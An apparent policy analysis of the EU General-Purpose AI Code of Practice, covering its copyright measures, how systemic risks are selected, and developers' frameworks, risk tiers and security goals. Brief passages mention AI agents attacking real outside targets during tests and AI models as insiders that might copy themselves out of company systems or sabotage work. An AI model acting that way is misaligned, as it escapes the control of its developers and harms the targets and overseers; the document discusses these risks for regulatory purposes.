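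Measure 1.3 preserves the right to reserve a work "in any appropriate manner", including by methods outside the list. A developer can therefore comply fully with the measure and still infringe copyright by missing a valid reservation.

Signatories must also publish information about their crawlers and give rightsholders a way to receive automatic notice of changes, such as a web feed. Publishers need this because robots.txt addresses crawlers by name, so an old list can miss a new crawler. Signatories that run a search engine are only encouraged to make sure that opting out of AI training does not directly harm a site's place in search results. That may be too little to make opting out feel safe for a publisher that depends on Google for readers.

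### The search for an agreed list

The Commission began looking for generally agreed protocols with a consultation that closed in January 2026. It plans to publish a list and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act* explains that the Commission will expect both the Code's signatories and other providers covered by the Act to respect the list.

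CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* reports that the consultation assessed seven opt-out protocols and revealed strong disagreement. A workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve the disagreement. CEPIC (2026), which represents picture agencies, asked the AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata, the captions, credits and rights information that photographers embed in image files. An opt-out in the metadata stays with the image when it is copied to other sites, so it would also work for photographers who have no website of their own.

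De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, published by the technology industry's Disruptive Competition Project, argues that anyone can alter metadata, that it is "routinely stripped" from files and that it cannot reliably show who owns a work. He also rejects TDMRep, a protocol that French publishers developed through a community group of the web standards body W3C, because it never became a formal W3C standard. In his view, "None of the seven opt-out solutions explored so far is fit for purpose." He wants the Commission to leave the work to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body responsible for robots.txt.

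De Champris argues persuasively that a crawler cannot detect an opt-out in metadata that has been stripped from a picture. But robots.txt fails for the same pictures in a different way, which is a reason to have several opt-out methods. He also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops and left AI developers underrepresented. However, the Commission had planned to invite every signatory of the Code by default, so the largest developers could speak for themselves.

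A registry might avoid the technical problem. The Commission has been completing a study of one that would use digital fingerprints, which identify a work from its content even after someone removes the metadata. The European Parliament wants the EU Intellectual Property Office to manage a limited number of standard formats and keep the list of exclusions. It also says a new system must not override rightsholders' existing refusals. This condition matters because, under international copyright treaties, protection cannot depend on registration, which is also why the Commission describes the registry as a complement to other opt-outs.

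Support for standardisation comes from parties that might be expected to disagree. Biga's *The Battle for Data* (2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out system against a licensing requirement but accepts that it needs "standardised, machine-readable reservations". *Key Issues* (October 2026), from the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons, proposes both a standard and an EU registry. It also complains that there is still no agreed standard and that developers do not respect even existing tools such as robots.txt.

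De Champris reported in September that the Commission had delayed its second workshop after the disagreement at the first. Until the talks produce a list or a standards body adopts a new protocol, robots.txt remains the only opt-out the Code clearly requires signatories to follow.

### Output that copies training material

Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and can then reproduce a song lyric or a news article almost word for word. Measure 1.4 requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing manner, and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of use. The measure applies whether a signatory puts the model into its own product or supplies it to another business.

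The second draft targeted output "identical or recognisably similar" to works used in training. COMMUNIA opposed the similarity test as a risk to users' rights. A parody has to resemble its target, so a filter that blocks anything recognisable would also block lawful parodies, as well as lawful quotations. The third draft, from March, dropped the test but was lenient on copying, as it called only for reasonable efforts against memorisation that led a model to infringe "repeatedly". The final text is stricter on developers, to the benefit of rightsholders, because a single infringing copy is enough to trigger the measure. Access advocates also gained, because output that merely resembles a work is not covered unless it unlawfully reproduces protected content.

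COMMUNIA had pointed out that a licence that bans certain uses does not count as open source, and the third draft exempted developers of open models from imposing such a ban. The final text keeps most of this exemption, and these developers need only warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited. The promise of technical safeguards still applies to them, and it is hard to keep once other people run the model on their own computers and can remove a filter.

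In November 2025 the Munich regional court went further than Measure 1.4 in a case GEMA had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that the models behind ChatGPT contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this memorisation was itself a copy under copyright law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* adds that, in the court's view, the exception for text and data mining covered neither the memorisation nor the output of the lyrics.

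The difference affects how a developer should comply, because a filter that intercepts lyrics before they reach the user may well satisfy Measure 1.4 but leaves the copy inside the model. According to Conventus Law's *Germany landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, the court acknowledged that removing the copy would be difficult but still held providers responsible for preventing further infringements. The OpenAI ruling is under appeal at Munich's higher regional court. If higher courts agree with it, the Code's safeguards will cover infringing outputs but not the copies inside models. The Munich court repeated its reasoning on memorisation in the Suno case, although a British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image model.

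*Like Company v Google* concerns a different kind of output. Gemini can retrieve a news article from the web when a user asks about it, without having trained on it. Szpunar's opinion, as Rijo describes it, would let chatbots repeat the facts in an article. But a chatbot's provider could infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot bypassed a paywall or a block on bots, or if its answer followed the article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer needed the original. Measure 1.4 covers only training content, so signatories have made no promise about articles that a chatbot retrieves without training on them. Retrieval is the more urgent threat for many news publishers, since a good summary can replace a visit to their site the same day. The European Parliament wants developers to obtain express consent for such uses, which would require new legislation.

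### Complaints

Under Measure 1.5, a signatory must name a contact point for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints from them or their representatives, including collecting societies such as GEMA. It must handle complaints diligently and "within a reasonable time", but may ignore any that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat one it has already answered from the same rightsholder.

The chapter sets no deadline for answering copyright complaints. An illustrator who thinks a company ignored her opt-out is owed a response only within a reasonable time, while downstream businesses that ask for technical information get an answer within 14 days. The European Parliament has called for a "time-bound complaint mechanism that provides effective redress". Developers can reply that a copyright complaint may take longer to investigate than a technical question, and that millions of people own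 copyrights, but these are better reasons for a longer deadline than for having none.

Complaints must also be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", and they may concern only breaches of the chapter. A rightsholder would need to know which crawler copied her work and when, but the published training-content summaries rarely help her find out.

### A newspaper article in someone else's dataset

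An example shows the gaps between the Code and copyright law. A newspaper puts its articles behind a paywall and disallows all AI crawlers in its robots.txt file. A data company bypasses both, copies the articles and offers them in a large dataset. A year later, a developer that has signed the Code downloads the dataset and trains a model on it.

If the developer had sent its own crawler, the newspaper's position would be strong. Measure 1.2 forbids bypassing the paywall, and Measure 1.3 requires the crawler to follow robots.txt. Both measures also apply if the developer hired the data company to crawl for it, since they cover crawlers that others use on a signatory's behalf.

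Here, though, the data company acted on its own behalf, and neither promise covers the developer's download. Measure 1.3 states that it does not change how copyright law applies to content "scraped or crawled from the internet by third parties". The final text dropped a separate measure from the third draft, under which signatories would have made reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind such datasets followed robots.txt. The deletion helped developers, particularly small ones that rely on public datasets and have little power to question whoever compiled them, but rightsholders lost the only promise that addressed datasets crawled by third parties. COMMUNIA had already criticised the third draft for limiting its opt-out measures to crawling, when crawling is only one of the ways developers acquire data.

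The newspaper must therefore rely on general copyright law. The developer made its own copies when it downloaded and processed the dataset, and it needs the exception to cover them. The newspaper can argue that nobody had lawful access to articles taken from behind a paywall. The Suno ruling supports this, although Suno had done the scraping itself. The newspaper can also argue that its reservation still counts, because the directive refers to reserving the use of a work, not of a particular web page. The developer might reply that the dataset came without the robots.txt file, so it could not see the reservation. It is uncertain which side would win, but the paywall makes the newspaper's case stronger than most.

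Other parts of the chapter still have some use. Measure 1.1 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law as a whole, and a policy that ignored third-party datasets would be hard to defend before the AI Office. Measure 1.4 applies if the model reproduces the articles, wherever the developer got them. A complaint under Measure 1.5 could rely on either measure, but not on the third party's copying alone.

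The newspaper's greatest difficulty may be finding out whether its articles were used. It might never find out, because the training-content summary need only name the large public dataset that contained them. The European Parliament has proposed stricter disclosure rules. If a developer failed to meet them, courts would presume that it had used the work unless it proved otherwise. This presumption would help most in cases like this one, where the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

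### Whether the chapter weakens the law or exceeds it

Rightsholder coalitions say that the chapter weakens existing law and puts the burden on them. The first claim is hard to sustain legally, because the chapter's recitals state that copyright depends on prior consent unless an exception applies, and that following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. The claim is stronger in practice. A regulator that checks signatories against the five measures will look at crawlers and robots.txt, and will have less reason to look at purchased datasets or unlisted opt-outs. Few authors can afford to sue over what the regulator doesn't check.

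The complaint about the burden on rightsholders is even stronger. A rightsholder has to learn about opt-outs, choose a format that developers recognise, keep track of new crawlers and then prove that a company ignored the opt-out. The European Parliament calls current opt-out systems "often impractical". Most of this burden comes from the directive, which the chairs could not change, but they could have kept the checks on third-party datasets and the public summary of the policy.

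Developers complain that the chapter goes beyond the Act. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with copyright law, but it doesn't mention technical safeguards on output or a complaints procedure. The objection to the safeguards is weak, because infringing output breaches copyright law and the policy could hardly leave it out. The objection to the complaints procedure is more convincing, although a duty to answer complaints from rightsholders is a small addition.

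They also object that the Code draws them into copyright questions that courts haven't settled. A company that promises safeguards against infringing output may seem to accept responsibility for what users make its model produce, and a claimant might quote that promise in court. The chairs tried to limit this risk by applying the measure only to "infringing" output, which leaves judges to decide what infringes. The Munich rulings suggest that developers could face liability even without signing, so a company gains less by staying out of this chapter, as xAI did.

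Access advocates take positions that would satisfy neither record companies nor large AI developers. COMMUNIA wanted firmer opt-outs and more disclosure, but fewer restrictions on what models may produce. Creative Commons is concerned that uncertainty about the exceptions discourages public-interest research, and asks the EU to broaden Article 3 of the directive, a separate exception for scientific research.

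The Parliament welcomed the chapter's "direction of travel" but noted shortcomings and asked for regular updates. The Commission replied that it would adapt the Code based on experience. It is also preparing a review of the 2019 directive, including the exception for text and data mining, and has promised to explore new measures on licensing and enforcing rightsholders' claims. If that review leads lawmakers to replace the opt-out with a licensing requirement, the promises about robots.txt will lose most of their purpose, and the chairs' successors will have to rewrite Measure 1.3.

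## Which risks developers must assess

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a signatory lists the systemic risks its model poses, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. Most of the chapter's commitments depend on this list, and the chapter requires no testing for risks that aren't on it. Every signatory must list four specified risks and identify any others itself. The first two drafts required signatories to list discrimination as a risk. Dropping that requirement in March 2025 started a dispute that the final text did not end.

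### What makes a risk systemic

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread through the products built on a model, and be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

The words "specific to" cause most of the disagreement. Read narrowly, they exclude any risk that less advanced models also pose. Detailed help with making a nerve agent might qualify, if only the best models can give it. A prejudiced assessment of a job application would not, because much older models could produce one too. Read broadly, the words cover any risk that the most advanced models make significantly worse, even if only because so many products depend on those models.

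*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) defends the broad reading. The paper, from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, relies on Recital 110 of the Act, which lists harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of systemic risks and describes such risks as growing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. The recital supports the broad reading but doesn't settle the matter, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

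### How a signatory draws up its list

Under Measure 2.1, in Zacherl's copy of the Code, four "specified" risks go on the list automatically:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging, for example by lowering the barriers for someone who wants to build a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
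- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

To find any other systemic risks, the signatory first compiles candidates from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It must also consider outside research, what it knows about its own and similar models (including past incidents), and relevant information from the AI Office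 or its scientific panel.

The signatory then analyses the sources and characteristics of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources, such as a model's ability to operate autonomously, its tendency towards "discriminatory bias" and its number of users. Appendix 1.2 lists three "essential" characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65), and six "contributing" ones. A risk has a contributing characteristic if, for example, it grows with the model's reach, develops faster than anyone can respond or is hard to reverse. The Code doesn't state how many contributing characteristics a risk must have.

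Finally, the signatory decides which candidate risks are systemic. Under a recital of the chapter that invokes the precautionary principle, signatories should consider where adoption and research are heading if the data are too poor for a complete assessment.

Measure 2.2 requires developers to write "appropriate" scenarios describing how each risk on the list might lead to harm. These scenarios affect how demanding the later tests are, because testers must try to get at least as much out of the model as the people in a misuse scenario could. A scenario about a lone amateur therefore justifies a milder test than one about a group with trained chemists.

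The AI Office can check a signatory's selection of risks through the Model Report, which must describe how the signatory looked for risks of the five types. The signatory must also keep a record of its key decisions and produce it on request. The chapter does not expressly require the signatory to give a reason for each candidate risk it rejected.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

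The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required developers to assess six risks. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, reduced the number to five because the chairs had made the automation of AI research part of loss of human oversight. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) lists the risks that were still compulsory to assess in March 2025.

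| Version | Compulsory risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may identify more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories must consider a list of additional risks |
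| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Signatories must consider a longer list, now including discrimination, but select only risks specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must search five types of risk and keep those that meet the definition |

The second draft's entry on discrimination covered bias in the model itself, such as a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products, and excluded deliberate misuse. The draft said the chairs had chosen the compulsory risks partly by considering whether international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model's provider could meaningfully assess it and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. In December the chairs apparently thought discrimination met these criteria well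 enough, but three months later they moved it off the compulsory list.

Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) warned that the requirements were moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, wanted a standardised assessment that individual providers could not adjust at their discretion.

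"Voluntary" slightly overstates the change. As CDT's analysis acknowledges, providers were still supposed to consider the other risks under the March draft where they were reasonably foreseeable. The change also affected discrimination much more than child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commissioner Virkkunen, objected to the downgrading of both kinds of material, along with fundamental rights, but providers had not been required to assess either one before. The first draft had invited views on how to treat them, and the second had listed them among the additional risks.

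The final text addressed some of the critics' objections. Every signatory must look for five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and the examples it must draw on include discrimination and both kinds of abusive imagery. The chairs named harm to public mental health and concentration of power, which the second draft had not. They also described harmful manipulation as a possible threat to fundamental rights, so one compulsory risk covers part of what the critics wanted. But they did not make it compulsory again to assess discrimination, and they kept the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities.

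### Whether other laws already deal with these harms

The chairs said they made the March change because the risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They cited the Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which restrains the largest technology companies). CDT's analysis finds gaps in each of these laws.

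Recruitment software is an example of the gap in the AI Act's own rules. The software counts as high-risk, so its maker must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the software's design or by giving users technical information. If bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the software may not remove it. Makers of high-risk systems must also examine their training data for bias, but CDT reads this duty as covering the model's training data only if the same company provides both the model and the system. Products outside the high-risk categories may not be subject to these duties.

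This is the most convincing part of CDT's case. The software company can test the software's decisions or switch to another model. But if twenty companies build on the same model, each has to find the same fault for itself, when the developer could look once for all of them. The Code's documentation form doesn't even give the companies the developer's description of how it looked for bias.

The case is weaker for privacy. CDT points out that data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data and so falls under the GDPR. It wanted the Code to standardise the safeguards. Standard safeguards would be useful, but the GDPR already has some effect here. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, who share CDT's position, report that several authorities opened investigations connected to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app and its R1 model.

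The two platform laws require few AI developers to assess these risks. The Digital Services Act requires only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, so a developer that just sells access to its model has no such duty. The chairs also cited the Digital Markets Act, but it does not require anyone to assess these risks.

Equality law still applies to the employer or bank that uses the software. But a rejected applicant would have trouble tracing the decision to a model, and the case would be against the employer or bank. The chairs' explanation is fairly convincing for privacy but unconvincing for discrimination.

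### Whether rights harms are specific to the most advanced models

The wording of Article 3(65) gave the chairs stronger support. It requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and biased output long predates today's most advanced models. When the Code came out, the chairs of the safety groups urged the Commission to announce that it would enforce the duties as "only applying to risks that are specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their main worry was that the rules would soon cover too many models, but the request also shows which reading they preferred.

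CDT responds that the narrow reading makes providers apply the same filter twice. It argues that because the Act has already singled out the most capable models, the Code should require providers to assess all the serious risks those models pose. That is sensible policy but a weaker reading of the law, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk separately from the computing threshold used to select models.

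Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues make a better legal point, using DeepSeek's R1 as an example. DeepSeek says it trained the model with less computation than the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk, partly based on how many people and businesses use it. If a model's reach can help bring it under the rules, it seems strange to ignore harms that come from that reach. They also note that Recital 110 comes almost entirely from the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international agreement on advanced AI that asks developers to address bias and privacy.

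CDT also cites research on bias itself, in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it. This undermines the assumption that bias is an old problem that will go away as models improve. The finding is good evidence that the risk grows with capabilities, which the Code calls a contributing characteristic. It is only partial evidence for the essential characteristic, that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, because the smaller models were prejudiced too.

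Developers also object that some risks can't be measured by testing the model alone. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register that takes the providers' side, argues that compulsory risks must be "specific, clear, and assessable at model level". Such tests can show a tendency to prejudice, but they can't show how many people will lose a job or a loan because of it, since the same model might rank job applicants in one product and write birthday poems in another.

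The paper used this argument to oppose putting harmful manipulation on the compulsory list, since manipulation depends heavily on how a business deploys a model and Article 5 of the Act already prohibits manipulative techniques in AI systems. The chairs kept harmful manipulation on the list anyway, so they can't have considered difficulty of measurement or overlap with other rules decisive. They could have treated discrimination the same way.

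The objection about measurement is even weaker for child sexual abuse material. The lobbying paper itself, in its comments on documentation, cites this material as an example of unsuitable training data that developers can identify with more legal clarity. Often only the developers can check a model's training data for it. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recall that outsiders found abuse material in LAION-5B, a large image dataset, only because the dataset was open.

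### Where a provider may drop discrimination

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that recruitment firms and banks across the EU plan to build into their software. The signatory has to include discrimination in its list of candidate risks, because Appendix 1.1 names it and the planned uses make it an obvious danger.

The first factors in the analysis also make it harder for a provider to exclude the risk of unfair hiring and lending decisions. The Code lists both discriminatory bias and a large number of business users as sources of systemic risk. The harm grows with the model's reach, and someone who has lost a job or a home loan may never fully recover. The risk probably also has two of the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. Unfair decisions across several countries' job and credit markets would be a significant impact, and a fault in one model would spread to every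 product that uses it.

The remaining essential characteristic is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the provider can use it to take discrimination off the list. It can compare the new model with older and smaller ones. If they show similar bias in the same tasks, it can conclude that the risk isn't specific to those capabilities. It then describes its process in the Model Report and keeps a record of the decision. This is lawful on the narrow reading of Article 3(65).

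After that, the chapter no longer requires the provider to write scenarios about discrimination, test the model for it or decide how much of it is acceptable. Outside evaluators don't have to look at it either, because their task covers only risks on the list. If the model led to a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, the provider might still have to report a serious incident and take it into account the next time it went through the process.

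The same provider would find it harder to justify leaving discrimination off its list of risks if the recruitment firms planned to let the model run the whole selection, from reading applications to interviewing and rejecting candidates, with hardly any human involvement. If only the most advanced models can do that, the risk of discrimination on this scale depends on a high-impact capability, even though the bias itself is old, and the provider should keep it on the list. Appendix 1.3 supports this argument because it treats the level of human oversight as a source of risk. As models take over more complicated work, comparisons with older models will become less persuasive.

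The AI Office could also make it harder for providers to avoid assessing some risks without changing the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the office's guidance. The office noted in the second draft that systemic risk must mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they sign, and that parts of the risk list might fit better in its own guidelines. If the office adopted the broad reading in its guidance, providers would have to assess most large models for discrimination risks, though a provider could challenge the guidance in court.

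### Whether the compulsory risks are too speculative

Critics have also attacked the list for what it includes. CDT (2024) complained that the first draft's list, when assessing discrimination was still compulsory, was "overly focused on potentially severe risks" whose likelihood or even definition was unclear. It wanted more attention to harms with better evidence. CDT also expected providers to concentrate on whatever the Code named, even if the list was not exhaustive. Hugging Face thought the first draft neglected disruptions to essential services, which it compared to the worldwide computer outage caused by a faulty CrowdStrike update. The final text includes such disruptions among its examples, but assessing them is not compulsory.

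Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment on the third draft, accepts only cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers can measure and limit. On biological weapons, it cites a study that found no immediate risk from models available at the time. On manipulation, it sees no convincing evidence that more capable models play a major role in online misinformation, and it objects that developers may decide for themselves what is "harmful". It calls loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, and gives little weight to the research supporting this concern because most of that research comes from companies that profit when their models seem powerful.

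Hugging Face's main worry is the effect on small and open developers. Without scientific consensus on how to test for a risk, no developer can prove that it has tested properly. A large company can still produce a report that looks relevant, but a small team that relies on shared, established methods has none to use. Hugging Face proposed moving the three disputed risks to the list of other risks until the Code's next review.

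The chairs' criteria from the second draft help explain why they disagreed. Besides existing practice, they considered whether a harm could develop quickly, whether it was irreversible and whether a few people could cause it. Biological weapons and loss of control are serious by all or most of these criteria, even if there is little evidence that they are likely. The precautionary principle also supports assessing such risks. A study of current models also can't reveal much about the next generation, and the one Hugging Face cited called for better ways to study future models.

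Loss of control has seemed less speculative since the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked real outside targets during tests. The Code's definition includes models that people can no longer reliably direct, and the agents' behaviour is at least a warning that this could happen. The incidents don't show that a model can prevent people from shutting it down, which the definition also covers.

The complaint about testing is harder to dismiss, because a small developer may still not know how to measure a danger after an incident has shown it to be real. The final text partly addresses this by letting a signatory do less testing if its model is no more capable than one already assessed as safe and raises no materially different scenarios. The signatory must still identify the risks and think through those scenarios first.

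## How much freedom developers keep in judging their own risks

The Safety and Security chapter prescribes in detail how signatories must analyse and reduce the systemic risks it lists, but it doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory chooses its own limit and has to justify it to the AI Office.

Developers want the Code to specify results and let them choose the methods, and its chairs mostly agreed. In the second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, they said a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". Safety researchers and civil society groups object to letting a company with money at stake decide what is safe enough. They want common thresholds, measurable indicators and published reports.

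Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, compares AI with aviation in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The US aviation regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Papadatos wants future rules to set explicit limits for AI too, but concedes that they are hard to define for every risk. Aviation regulators have decades of flight records, while nobody has comparable data on how often a model would help someone build a weapon. Any limit set today would therefore be a guess, whether a regulator or a company set it, and the company would have a commercial interest in the answer.

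### The Framework

A signatory first writes down its own rules in a Framework. Measure 1.1, in Zacherl's copy of the Code, requires it to cover:

- the points in a model's development at which the company will run quick interim tests
- the risk tiers and other criteria by which it will accept or reject a risk, with reasons
- the safeguards it would need at each tier, in outline
- estimates of when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far
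- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed
- who is responsible for each part of the process, and how the company will update the Framework

The Code also requires a company to approve its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model qualifies for the extra duties, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval. The company must then review the Framework at least once a year and record any times it broke its own rules. The second draft had called for a review every six months.

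The Framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond "best practice" to the forefront of research, governance and technology. Best practice is whatever providers of these models accept as best, so requiring only that would let the companies set their own standard. Because the Code requires more, a company can't defend a weak Framework just by showing that its competitors' Frameworks are equally weak.

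### Testing the model and estimating the risk

For each risk, Commitment 3 requires signatories to gather general information (such as research papers and records of past incidents), test the model, work out how harm could occur, estimate how likely and severe it would be, and keep monitoring the model after release.

The tests must be state-of-the-art and include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour. Testers need enough computing power, access and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

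The signatory chooses the tests and the form of its risk estimate. It may give a range of probabilities and a cost in euros, or just a word such as "moderate", which gives the AI Office little to check. But Papadatos considers the duty to estimate risk a major advance, because companies had mostly done no more than compare test scores with capability thresholds.

The second draft included numerical targets, called key performance indicators, for much of this work. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) described them as preliminary examples. The table compares some of these targets with the final text.

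| Subject | Target in the second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State-of-the-art evaluations | 80% of those used for the highest risk tier | All evaluations in a full assessment |
| Reproduced evaluations | 50% of those used for the highest tier | Evaluations must be reproducible |
| Effort to draw out the model's abilities | For the highest tier, 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest non-safety project | Enough to match likely misusers |
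| Exploratory safety research | 10% of research hours at larger companies | Open-ended testing, with no set amount |
| Limits on risk | An unacceptable tier for every risk | At least one tier not yet reached, or other criteria for some risks |

The chairs dropped the indicators in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead, and that stakeholders should not expect indicators in the final version.

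This weakened oversight less than it might seem. Many of the targets measured effort, and a company could have reached 80% while leaving out a few useful tests that take little effort. The final text requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. An expert can learn more about a test from these samples than from a percentage. But companies are now harder to compare. If every company had reported its hours, the AI Office could have quickly seen which ones spent the least time on safety testing.

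### Where a company draws the line

Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers that are measurable and refer to the model's capabilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a sample tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches it when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe this tier and that the safeguards the template suggests may not be sufficient.

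For each risk, the company must define at least one tier that its model has not reached. It may use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk, but not for the four risks that every signatory must assess. It must then explain how it uses its tiers to decide what is acceptable, for each risk and for all of them together. The Code does not specify where a tier should begin or how much risk is too much.

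The second draft went further towards common limits by calling for tiers, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", in line with any AI Office guidance on what is unacceptable. The final text leaves out the common scale, so one company may demand strong safeguards for a model that another would release with few. But the final text is stricter in requiring tiers to be measurable, which the second draft did not expressly do, and the second draft also let companies define tiers by scenarios or expected harm.

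CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies set their own risk tolerance but sees an advantage in making them set it in advance, so that they can't adjust it when a release is due. The Code gives less protection than this suggests, because a company needs its Framework in place only two weeks before a release, and Measure 1.3 allows later changes if the company records how and why it made them. A company could therefore raise a risk tier shortly before a launch. It would have to explain the change in a document that goes to the AI Office, which should deter the most blatant changes but doesn't prohibit them.

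Measure 4.2 gives developers less freedom. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

### Safeguards and protection against theft

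Commitment 5 does not require any particular safeguard. Its examples include removing dangerous material from training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and initially limiting access to vetted users. The safeguards a company chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit how it releases the model.

The security rules are more specific, although the chairs loosened them too. The second draft required protection against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", in line with SL3, a security level defined by the research institute RAND. It encouraged companies that expected attacks by states to aim higher. Under the final text, each signatory defines its own Security Goal, in which it names the attackers it intends to stop.

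That goal must at least cover insiders and outside groups not connected to a state. The insiders include AI models, which might copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage its work. The glossary describes an outside group of this kind as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure, which seems to be much the same attacker as in the second draft. The company must also plan for any other attackers it expects, but it decides whether those include a foreign intelligence service.

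An appendix lists measures such as encrypting the model's parameters and checking the background of staff who can access them. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply if the model is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Less work for "similarly safe or safer" models

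A signatory can skip some of the work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called the safe reference model. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have passed a full assessment, with its Model Report in the AI Office's hands. The company must know enough about how the model works and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It then has to show that the new model:

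- creates no materially different scenario for harm
- scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase it
- has no other known difference that would materially increase the risk

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk on the company's list, the company need not update its Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

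The second draft had a vaguer version of this rule. It encouraged companies to test less if most AI safety researchers would expect two models to have a very similar risk profile, and let them ask the AI Office if in doubt. The final criteria are easier to apply because they don't depend on what most researchers would expect. They are also lenient toward models from before July 2025, which can serve as references without having gone through the Code's process. This leniency matters less as time passes, since a model that old can serve as a reference only for models no more capable than itself.

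The rule saves large developers a lot of work on smaller or cheaper versions of their models, but it helps newcomers much less. A start-up has no earlier model of its own, and it can't use a competitor's closed model instead because it would need access to the parameters and all the other information required for a full assessment.

### What the AI Office and the public receive

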